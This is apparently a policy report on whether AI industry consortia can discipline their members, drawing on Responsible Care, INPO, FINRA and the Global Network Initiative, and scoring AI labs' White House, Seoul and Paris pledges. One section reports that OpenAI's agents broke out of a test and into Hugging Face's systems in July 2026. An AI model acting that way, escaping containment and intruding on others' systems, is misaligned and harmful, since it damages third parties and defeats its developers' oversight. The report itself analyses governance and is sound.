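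An AI consortium can share jailbreaks or fund research without xAI or the Chinese labs. A rule that holds back each new model for two months is closer to an agreement to limit production, because a single outsider with a comparable model could take customers from every member that complies. Members will therefore tend to prefer rules that barely affect their business, and they may insist that more burdensome rules apply only if outsiders accept them too. That condition gives a member that never wanted a strict rule a respectable reason to oppose it.

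Outsiders can also damage the members' reputation. If two outside labs each add five percentage points to the chance of a scandal that the public blames on the whole industry, each member loses 10 even if all six behave perfectly.

### When members follow the rules anyway

Companies keep some agreements that they could profitably break, and economists have several explanations. One is that members deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the six members agree to abandon their standard for good if they catch anyone breaking it. A member that skips the test once gains 5 this year but has a one-in-four chance of losing 20 in every later year, an expected loss of 5 a year. If the firm counts each year as half as important as the one before, the later losses add up to 5, the same as the gain. Any firm that gives later years more weight than that will comply.

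Repeated dealing deters breaches only if members expect to keep dealing with each other, can detect breaches reasonably often, and would carry out the punishment. A race weakens the first condition. If skipping is worth 25 because it might win the race, a firm complies only if next year counts for at least 83% as much as this year. A lab that expects someone to win within a year or two won't give the future that much weight.

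Abandoning the standard as punishment also costs each company that does it 20 a year, so they would be tempted to forgive the offender and carry on. A punishment that hurts only the offender is more credible. Lenox gives the example of lobstermen in some New England communities, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Companies that did something similar to a competitor would face lawsuits.

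A shared reputation can also discourage members from breaking the rules. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, other chemical companies' shares fell too, according to Lenox. But a shared loss deters an offender only if its own part of the loss is large enough and outsiders are likely to find out. In the six-member example, skipping would stay profitable unless a scandal cost the offender more than 200. If outsiders are unlikely to discover a failure, a shared reputation gives members a reason to help each other hide it.

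The threat of government action raises the cost of a scandal. Suppose a scandal would also lead to a law that costs each member 150. Skipping the test would then cost the firm 12.5 to save 10, so it would comply. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, reports that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that an impartial check on compliance also seems necessary.

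The threat works only if members believe that the government would act after a failure and would hold back if they behaved well. If they think a law is coming anyway, they have no hope of preventing it by following the voluntary standard. If they think no law will pass, they expect a scandal to cost them only the 100. They must also want to avoid the law. Anthropic's chief executive favours mandatory testing, which would bind the company's rivals too, so the prospect of a testing law may do little to keep Anthropic in line.

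## What happened when other industries set standards for their own members?

The American chemical industry provides the best evidence of how members behave when a consortium sets rules but doesn't punish violations. Only some chemical companies belonged to its programme, and the government published every large plant's emissions, so economists could compare members with non-members. Nuclear operators, stockbrokers and internet companies have also set their own standards, with very different arrangements for checking compliance and punishing violations.

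### Chemicals: Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. The Bhopal disaster had hurt the reputation of all chemical companies, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the association required all of its roughly 180 members to take part. They had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution, handling emergencies and protecting workers.

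The codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company choose the amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement in many ways, including by using less paper in its offices.

Each year companies also assessed their own progress and sent the association the result, signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to remove any member that persistently ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so. It had started to contact slow members and offer them help, an approach one of its board members called "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on embarrassment, since executives met often and could see who was behind.

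King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996 to find out whether this worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which US factories must report emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions for a plant of each size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

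Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to join, presumably because they had more reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were also more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. The simpler of two analyses found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The stricter analysis, which compared each firm with its own past, found no significant difference, but it relied on the few firms that joined or left partway through.

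King and Lenox found that members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms sped up. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so looking only at members would have made the programme seem successful. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have turned outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. They also said that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made members look dirtier than they were.

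That comparison has a weakness, because firms choose whether to join. If a firm joins because it is struggling to cut its pollution, the programme will look worse than it is. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, needed something that influenced whether a firm joined but had no direct effect on what a particular plant emitted. They used the characteristics of the firm's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. If plants whose owners joined for such reasons then pollute more or less than similar plants elsewhere, the programme is the likely cause.

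Their sample covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants owned by members raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Plants generally cut pollution by about 4% a year, so this increase offset nearly four years of progress. The estimate relies on a firm's plants not sharing cleaner technology with each other. It would be wrong if, for example, Dow's engineers installed a process in Louisiana that they had developed for New Jersey, although the draft describes statistical checks for this.

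The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting point. They found an improvement with both methods, but its size is uncertain.

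One plausible explanation is that a company suffers much of the harm from its own accidents, while its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its routine emissions. An explosion kills the company's workers and destroys its equipment, so its managers have good reason to use what they learn about safety at industry meetings. If this explanation is right, a consortium without penalties can help members do what is already in their interest, but does much less when good conduct only costs them money. For an AI lab, fixing an embarrassing jailbreak is more like preventing an explosion, while delaying a profitable launch for other people's safety is more like cutting emissions.

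The association, now the American Chemistry Council, decided in 2002 to bring in outside auditors and made certification compulsory from 2005. Andrew King wrote for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report had credited his research with Lenox for helping the programme to improve. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care*, members must now publicly report their performance, certify their management systems and undergo a third-party audit.

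Outside audits are the most common remedy for weak self-regulation, but two studies of a switch to third-party certification had disappointing results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

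The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, but they did not limit its emissions, so a plant with high emissions could pass if its paperwork was good. AI standards that require an auditor to confirm that a lab has a risk-management process could have the same weakness. Certification may also have come too late to reduce accidents much, if the earlier programme had already prevented the most easily avoided ones.

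The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) lists a 39% cut since 2017 in the sulphur oxides that members emit per unit of output. It gives no figure for non-members, so readers cannot tell how much of the cut is due to the programme and how much would have happened anyway. An AI consortium that publishes its members' progress will have the same problem. Outsiders will also find its claims harder to check, because no government database lists each lab's near misses as the Toxics Release Inventory lists each plant's emissions.

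### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on that accident had told the industry to police its own standards of excellence and had also called for strict government regulation. Thirty years later, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it works in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011).

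INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years with a team of about 20. Roughly a third are its own permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spends two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. It watches staff respond to simulated events and examines maintenance, training and how the plant investigates its own mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want managers to treat safety as ticking boxes.

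Each plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but once a year its president reveals every plant's grade to the chief executives of all the utilities at a private meeting. When the oil spill commission published its report, about 40% of plants had a 1 and between 10% and 15% had a 3 or a 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. At the dinner for all attendees, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

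Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its executives had only each other's self-assessments to judge by. Nuclear executives hear assessments from inspectors who have spent weeks at the plant, and they can act on a bad one. The oil spill commission reports that they may lend staff to a struggling utility.

Nuclear plant owners insure against damage and power interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company that the industry owns collectively. Its staff can visit INPO to look at the grades, and it charges better-rated plants lower premiums. It also requires owners either to belong to INPO or to prove that they have equivalent oversight. No owner has ever tried to prove equivalence, and the insurer's board would probably consider withdrawing cover from one that did, so a utility can't easily leave INPO.

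INPO's work is expensive. In 2010 it had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, or roughly $950,000 for each of the 104 US reactors. It matches industry salaries so that its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect. The Frontier Model Forum's dues came to about $3 million in fiscal 2025, about 3% of INPO's 2010 budget.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became the symbol of INPO's power. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to close the plant, and INPO then criticised the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. A letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of the company's board in January 1988 gives a fuller and less flattering chronology. The company's president, John Austin (1988),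 passed the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, found that performance at the Peach Bottom plant was declining, and INPO told the operating company's chief executive. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest grade. The company's managers reacted defensively, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to them and visited in person. INPO raised the grade to a 4 in late 1986. The plant kept running throughout this period, although the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

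The NRC closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant on 31 March 1987. Pate attributed the order to reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), a paper by the head of the NRC's staff, states that the agency acted after confirming information in its own investigation. INPO had identified the attitudes behind the problem more than two years earlier, but it needed the government to stop the reactors.

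With the plant closed, INPO became much more forceful. It formed a panel of industry experts at the request of the company's chief executive, and the panel told him and his colleagues that they were failing to accept responsibility. The company blamed the plant's operators and sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. When INPO reported more problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

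In December the company resisted letting INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate insisted, and INPO's reviewer found seven inches of interview notes. According to one or more interviewees, everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

Pate sent his letter directly to the board, bypassing the executives. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, quotes his objection that the reorganisation had mostly left "the same managers who have been ineffective" in the key positions. INPO, which normally keeps its findings secret, wanted the letter made public. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, little more than three weeks after Pate wrote it (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019).

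Three years of private warnings had failed to change the company's leadership, but a damning letter did so within weeks once the plant was closed and could not reopen without the regulator's consent. The NRC shut the plant down and later imposed a civil penalty that, according to the NRC (1988), was the largest ever for a utility. INPO provided inspectors who understood the plant, and because its verdict came from the industry itself, the company could not dismiss it as the opinion of bureaucrats.

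### How far the nuclear example carries

American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission the main figures, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output, and by 2010 it produced about 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to an average of zero, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard book on the subject, considers the industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful.

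It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their draft that when almost every firm in an industry joins a programme at once, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC was also inspecting the plants throughout, and utilities could earn more by keeping their reactors running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too leniently and asked whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial.

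King and Lenox list several conditions that made INPO's job easier than the chemical association's. INPO had fewer companies to deal with, government regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". There are even fewer frontier labs, but they compete intensely and have no regulator equivalent to the NRC.

Peer inspection would be especially awkward for AI because an engineer from a rival lab could learn how an unreleased model works. Nuclear utilities that serve different regions lose little when a neighbour's engineer tours the control room. The problem was milder in offshore drilling than it would be in AI, but officials still warned the oil spill commission that companies might refuse to reveal proprietary technology to each other. AI inspectors would also face a new model every few months, whereas reactors stay in one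 place and follow a small number of designs.

The oil spill commission also insisted that a self-policing body be separate from the industry's lobbyists. It ruled out the American Petroleum Institute, which had long opposed tougher safety rules. INPO's chief executive said INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power. The Frontier Model Forum chooses not to lobby, which helps, though its members all lobby for themselves.

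### Brokerage: FINRA

The oil spill commission used investment banking as an example of how self-policing can fail without compulsion. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices. In 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

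The SEC controls ordinary stockbroking far more tightly. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, took its present form in 2007, when its predecessor merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange, but the system dates from a 1938 law. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 individual brokers. Members' fees pay for most of its work, but its board has more public representatives than industry ones.

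The SEC supervises FINRA, which generally needs SEC approval to change a rule. The SEC inspects FINRA's work, can overturn its penalties on appeal, and can punish brokers directly if FINRA fails to. A broker who loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

FINRA examines firms, demands documents and testimony, and can impose fines, suspensions and expulsions. It can also bar a person from working for any member firm. Firms that deal with the public must be members, so someone FINRA has barred can't simply move to a non-member firm.

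In the early 2020s, FINRA barred roughly 200 people a year and expelled a handful of firms, and its fines usually totaled tens of millions of dollars annually. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for failings that included misleading information and system outages.

Compulsory membership has not rid the financial advice industry of offenders. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to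 employ more offenders already.

Most of the offences were less serious than the fraud or refusal to cooperate that usually leads to a bar, and ending a career over every customer dispute would be too harsh, though FINRA's critics can read these results as a failure to bar enough people. The weakness is that firms give so little weight to a dismissal by another firm. In response, FINRA adopted a rule, in force since 2022, that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside.

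This research was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free database called BrokerCheck. No AI consortium publishes anything similar about its members, so nobody could repeat the study for AI labs.

Expelling a member remains legally difficult even when a statute backs the power to do it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably could not put a company out of business without the government first checking its decision. The limit that comes with FINRA's legal power does not apply to purely private clubs, because they can't put anyone out of business.

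Much of FINRA's success also depends on what it regulates. Brokers keep records of trades, customers notice when their money disappears, and many rules are old and specific. Its examiners would find their job much harder if they had to decide whether a new AI model might help someone build a weapon.

### Internet companies: the Global Network Initiative

Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them jail a journalist, Shi Tao, and members of the US Congress had questioned all three companies about their business in China. GNI has no government backing. Its members promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when a government tells them to remove material or hand over data.

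Companies hold half the seats on GNI's board. Human rights groups, academics and investors share the other half, and there is an independent chair. The Partnership on AI has a similar balance, but GNI goes further by having its member companies assessed every few years. Each company picks an assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor studies the company's policies and a selection of real cases, such as an order to take down a video, and reports to the board. The board then votes on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow GNI's principles and is improving over time.

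The test is lenient, because a company can have handled several requests badly and still show good faith, and it may withhold documents on grounds of legal privilege or trade secrecy. The board approved every company it assessed in the first three rounds, which ended in 2020. The public sees a summary of each round with anonymous examples, so readers can't tell how close any company came to failing.

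The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned from GNI in October 2013. Four months earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed how much data the agency was obtaining from internet companies. US secrecy law barred the companies from discussing the agency's orders for data, even with their partners in GNI. The foundation decided it could no longer sign joint statements about companies that were not free to tell it the truth, though it blamed the government more than the companies.

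New York University's Center for Business and Human Rights left GNI in 2016, arguing that it was not holding companies to account firmly enough. That reason was closer to Access Now's complaint about the Partnership on AI. Other human rights groups have stayed. They may get more from the cases that assessors examine, and from regular contact with the people who answer government demands, than they would from a public condemnation.

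The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection could easily apply to AI. If a lab does classified work for a government, or has agreed not to disclose a dangerous capability, an outside assessor may certify the least important part of its conduct.

### Which features went with discipline

| | Can a firm leave and carry on? | Who checks | Strongest action | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
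| Responsible Care | Yes | Members themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Help for slow members, as of 2000 | More pollution than at similar non-members, but fewer accidents |
| INPO | Only at the risk of losing its insurance | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Pressed a utility's leaders until they left | Large gains, but no comparison group |
| FINRA | No, if it deals with the public | FINRA's examiners | Fines, bars and expulsions | Regular penalties, but many repeat offenders |
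| Global Network Initiative | Yes | Assessors whom the company picks from an approved list | None made public | No measured effect on conduct |

Only INPO and FINRA have clearly disciplined members against their will. At both, a firm that leaves puts its business at risk, and a government agency can act when the private body will not or cannot. Both employ full-time examiners and can demand to see how a member operates, although managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant tried to refuse.

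Outside checks did much less where firms were free to leave. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, brought in independent auditors, but its members' emissions did not measurably change. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has had independent assessors from early on and has not publicly failed anyone. Auditors can identify members that break the rules, but the consortium still has to be willing and able to act. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its grades as confidential as GNI's findings, so secrecy does not explain the difference. INPO's grades, however, reach an insurer and, in serious cases, a regulator.

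Four cases can't prove that any of these features caused the discipline. They are well-known examples rather than a random sample, and they differ in many ways. Governments watch nuclear plants and stockbrokers closely because accidents and frauds there frighten voters, and the same fear may have made those industries more careful regardless of the private body they set up. Only the chemicals case has a proper comparison between members and non-members, and its result depended on whether economists counted pollution or accidents.

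## Have AI companies kept the promises they made together?

Consortia rarely publish how well their members follow their guidance, so the closest evidence is what AI companies did after signing joint pledges. The signatories overlap heavily with the consortia's members, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Neither pledge carried a penalty for breaking it. This evidence is indirect because governments asked for the pledges, and a company may take a promise to the White House more seriously than advice from its own trade association.

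### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models (have people attack them to find dangerous flaws), share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and protect their models' weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run the model. The White House did not set up any way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

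*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It scores 16 companies using only what each had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

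The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got more than two of the three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because five companies with at most two points each could not bring the average above 21%. Some of the zeros are less serious than they look, because several of the companies mostly do not develop models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

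A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. It may have done so in private. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A lab has a good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, since the description could help a thief. But a reward for reporting flaws works only if outside researchers know about it, so a company that advertises no reward probably doesn't offer one. Half the companies scored zero on that commitment, and the average was 34%. These scores are the study's best evidence that companies broke promises.

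The scores can also overstate how well a company has kept its commitments. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the commitments were too vague to support a stricter test.

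### Labels on AI-generated images

The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of C2PA, which writes a standard for such labels, and all six got full marks. The other two did not belong to C2PA. Stability AI fell short of full marks, and Apple scored zero. Membership helped directly with one of the four questions, which was whether a company worked with its peers on a technical standard. The other three were about working products, such as watermarks and tools for detecting a company's own output. A C2PA member gives up little by labeling its images, so this promise is easy to keep, but these scores are the clearest sign in the study of companies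 using a consortium's standard.

### Did joining the Forum make companies behave better?

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

Part of the gap is circular, because belonging to the Forum could itself earn a company a point. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum that shares information, since they all belonged to the US government's AI consortium. Wang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that members of that consortium told each other about risks, so they gave a further point only to companies in a body that did this. Seven companies got it, mostly through the Forum. Each point is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this explains only a small part of the gap.

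Selection probably accounts for more. The Forum admits only companies that publish safety guidelines, and its members can afford staff to write long documents about their models. They were also among the first to sign the White House commitments. Inflection, the only other company in that first group, scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024.

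The economists who studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, could compare each plant's emissions before and after its owner joined. Wang and colleagues scored the AI companies only once, so nobody can tell whether the Forum's members became more open after joining or already were. It is also unclear how much the pledge itself changed what companies did. For example, every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, describing what they did to keep each promise and what they would have done without it.

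### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company would have to give up far more to keep this promise than to keep any of the White House commitments. The Seoul promises are also easier to check in one respect, because anyone can look for a framework on the company's website. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

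Twenty companies signed a promise that included publishing a framework, the part the public could check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a count in which eight of them had failed to publish one, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

The count covers only whether a framework exists, so a company could pass with a vague one. It could also publish a strict one and later rewrite it, as some companies did.

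### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

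Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The table shows their grades, with their White House scores where they have one.

| Company | Forum member? | White House score, end of 2024 | Safety framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | 77% | C | C |
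| Meta | Yes | 67% | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | Did not sign | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Did not sign | F | F |

The two rankings of the four Forum members are almost the same, but both depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

More than two years after Seoul, Z.ai still had not published a framework, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. The larger labs had published frameworks and added detail to them, but the reviewers found that these often lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold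 to a decision about release.

The most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached one of their red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The sentence the labs signed in Seoul in May 2024 made no exception for rivals, so a lab that will pause only if others do no longer seems to be keeping that promise. There is a respectable argument for the change. If one careful lab stops and its rivals carry on, the rivals take its customers and may reach the dangerous capability anyway, so the pause might achieve nothing. But the labs already had plenty of competitors when they signed, and could have made this argument then. The theory of free riding predicts this change.

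No company has publicly admitted to releasing a model despite it crossing one of the company's own thresholds, so the evidence is about companies weakening their promises rather than being caught breaking them. A lab can avoid having to make such an admission by rewriting a threshold before its models reach it.

The index has biases. The experts chose the weight of each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, though a careful lab could reject that statement. But these are only two of the 37 indicators and would not raise an F to a B.

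The Future of Life Institute is a partner of the Partnership on AI, as are Google, Meta and OpenAI. It graded its fellow partners through its own project, and the Partnership publishes no grades.

### Uptake of the Partnership on AI's guidance

Partnership on AI's main evidence that companies use its guidance is a set of case studies from 18 supporters of its Synthetic Media Framework. It published the last three in 2025, from Google and two civil society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa, and drew general lessons from the whole set.

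The case studies show that supporters could describe some of their work in the framework's terms, but they are much weaker evidence that the framework changed that work. Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft all wrote case studies, but they had co-founded C2PA in 2021, two years before the Partnership released the framework. Their case studies about labels could be entirely accurate even if they would have done the same work without the Partnership.

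A better test would not rely on the companies' own accounts. Researchers could upload labelled images to each supporter's platform every year and count how many labels survived and how many were visible to users. If the counts stayed flat, that would show the case studies had overstated the framework's effect, though a rise would not prove that the framework was responsible.

The Partnership has also written a progress report on how providers of large AI models document the models' effects after release. This is closer to an outside check, because the Partnership's staff examined the companies' practices, identified obstacles and made recommendations. But the Partnership's annual review gives no figure for how many providers follow its guidance. It mentions instead that NIST cited the report, which suggests influence on officials.

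Wang and colleagues provide a rough independent measure of documentation. By the end of 2024, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, and all except Apple reported uses for which their models were unsuitable. But OpenAI, a partner of the Partnership and the top scorer, did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Apple, one of the Partnership's founders, scored lowest overall.

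### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI belonged to both the Partnership and the Forum when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in, so neither body had to detect it. That makes the case a useful test of whether the other members would respond.

There is no public sign that either body punished OpenAI, though either may have raised the matter privately. The Forum's list of publications includes no statement about the break-in, and OpenAI was evidently still taking part in the Forum's work in November.

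There are reasons besides timidity not to fine or expel OpenAI. It isn't obvious which rule OpenAI broke. The Forum's entry criteria concern safety reviews and published guidelines, and a company can meet them and still fail to contain a test. Punishing a company that has admitted a failure might also persuade the next one to keep quiet. But these reasons don't explain why the Forum did not publish an account of what other labs should learn from the break-in, which would have been useful to everyone and could have avoided assigning blame.

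Hugging Face, the victim, does not belong to the Forum and was not on the Partnership's most recent published list of partners, so it could not demand an answer as a member of either body. It put its effort into the Open Secure AI Alliance instead.

### The Paris call

Four months after the break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed a declaration on AI safety. President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced it on 9 November 2026, with about 50 participants, many by video. According to the Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share timely information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which would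 cover a case like the break-in, since it began in a test.

Canada and the Netherlands published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, the Japanese lab Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the extra governments. Sakana AI may have withdrawn, or the Dutch version may have left it out by mistake.

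The texts also differ on verification. The Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. The Canadian copy does not, though Canada may have posted an earlier draft. Of these priorities, verification matters most for enforcement, so it would be useful to know which version each company agreed to.

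The companies on both lists of signatories are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Amazon and xAI are also missing from both lists, so only half the Forum's members signed. Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. They may have preferred it because it leaves companies to police themselves, while the Paris text calls for oversight by national authorities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris text.

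The declaration contains no penalties, deadlines or complaints procedure. Stanciuc reports that it also sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it lacks effective enforcement. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

Its strongest clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Companies must already follow any of these standards that their country has written into law, and the clause requires little of them where it has written none. The clause on outside testing is weaker, because developers need only support such testing where "appropriate" and in line with existing practices. A lab that already lets outsiders test some of its models could probably comply without changing anything.

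The declaration credits the Seoul commitments with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation, but does not mention that many signatories had failed to keep them. Mistral signed in Paris four months after the Future of Life Institute urged it to publish the full safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

### The Dumfries House Principles

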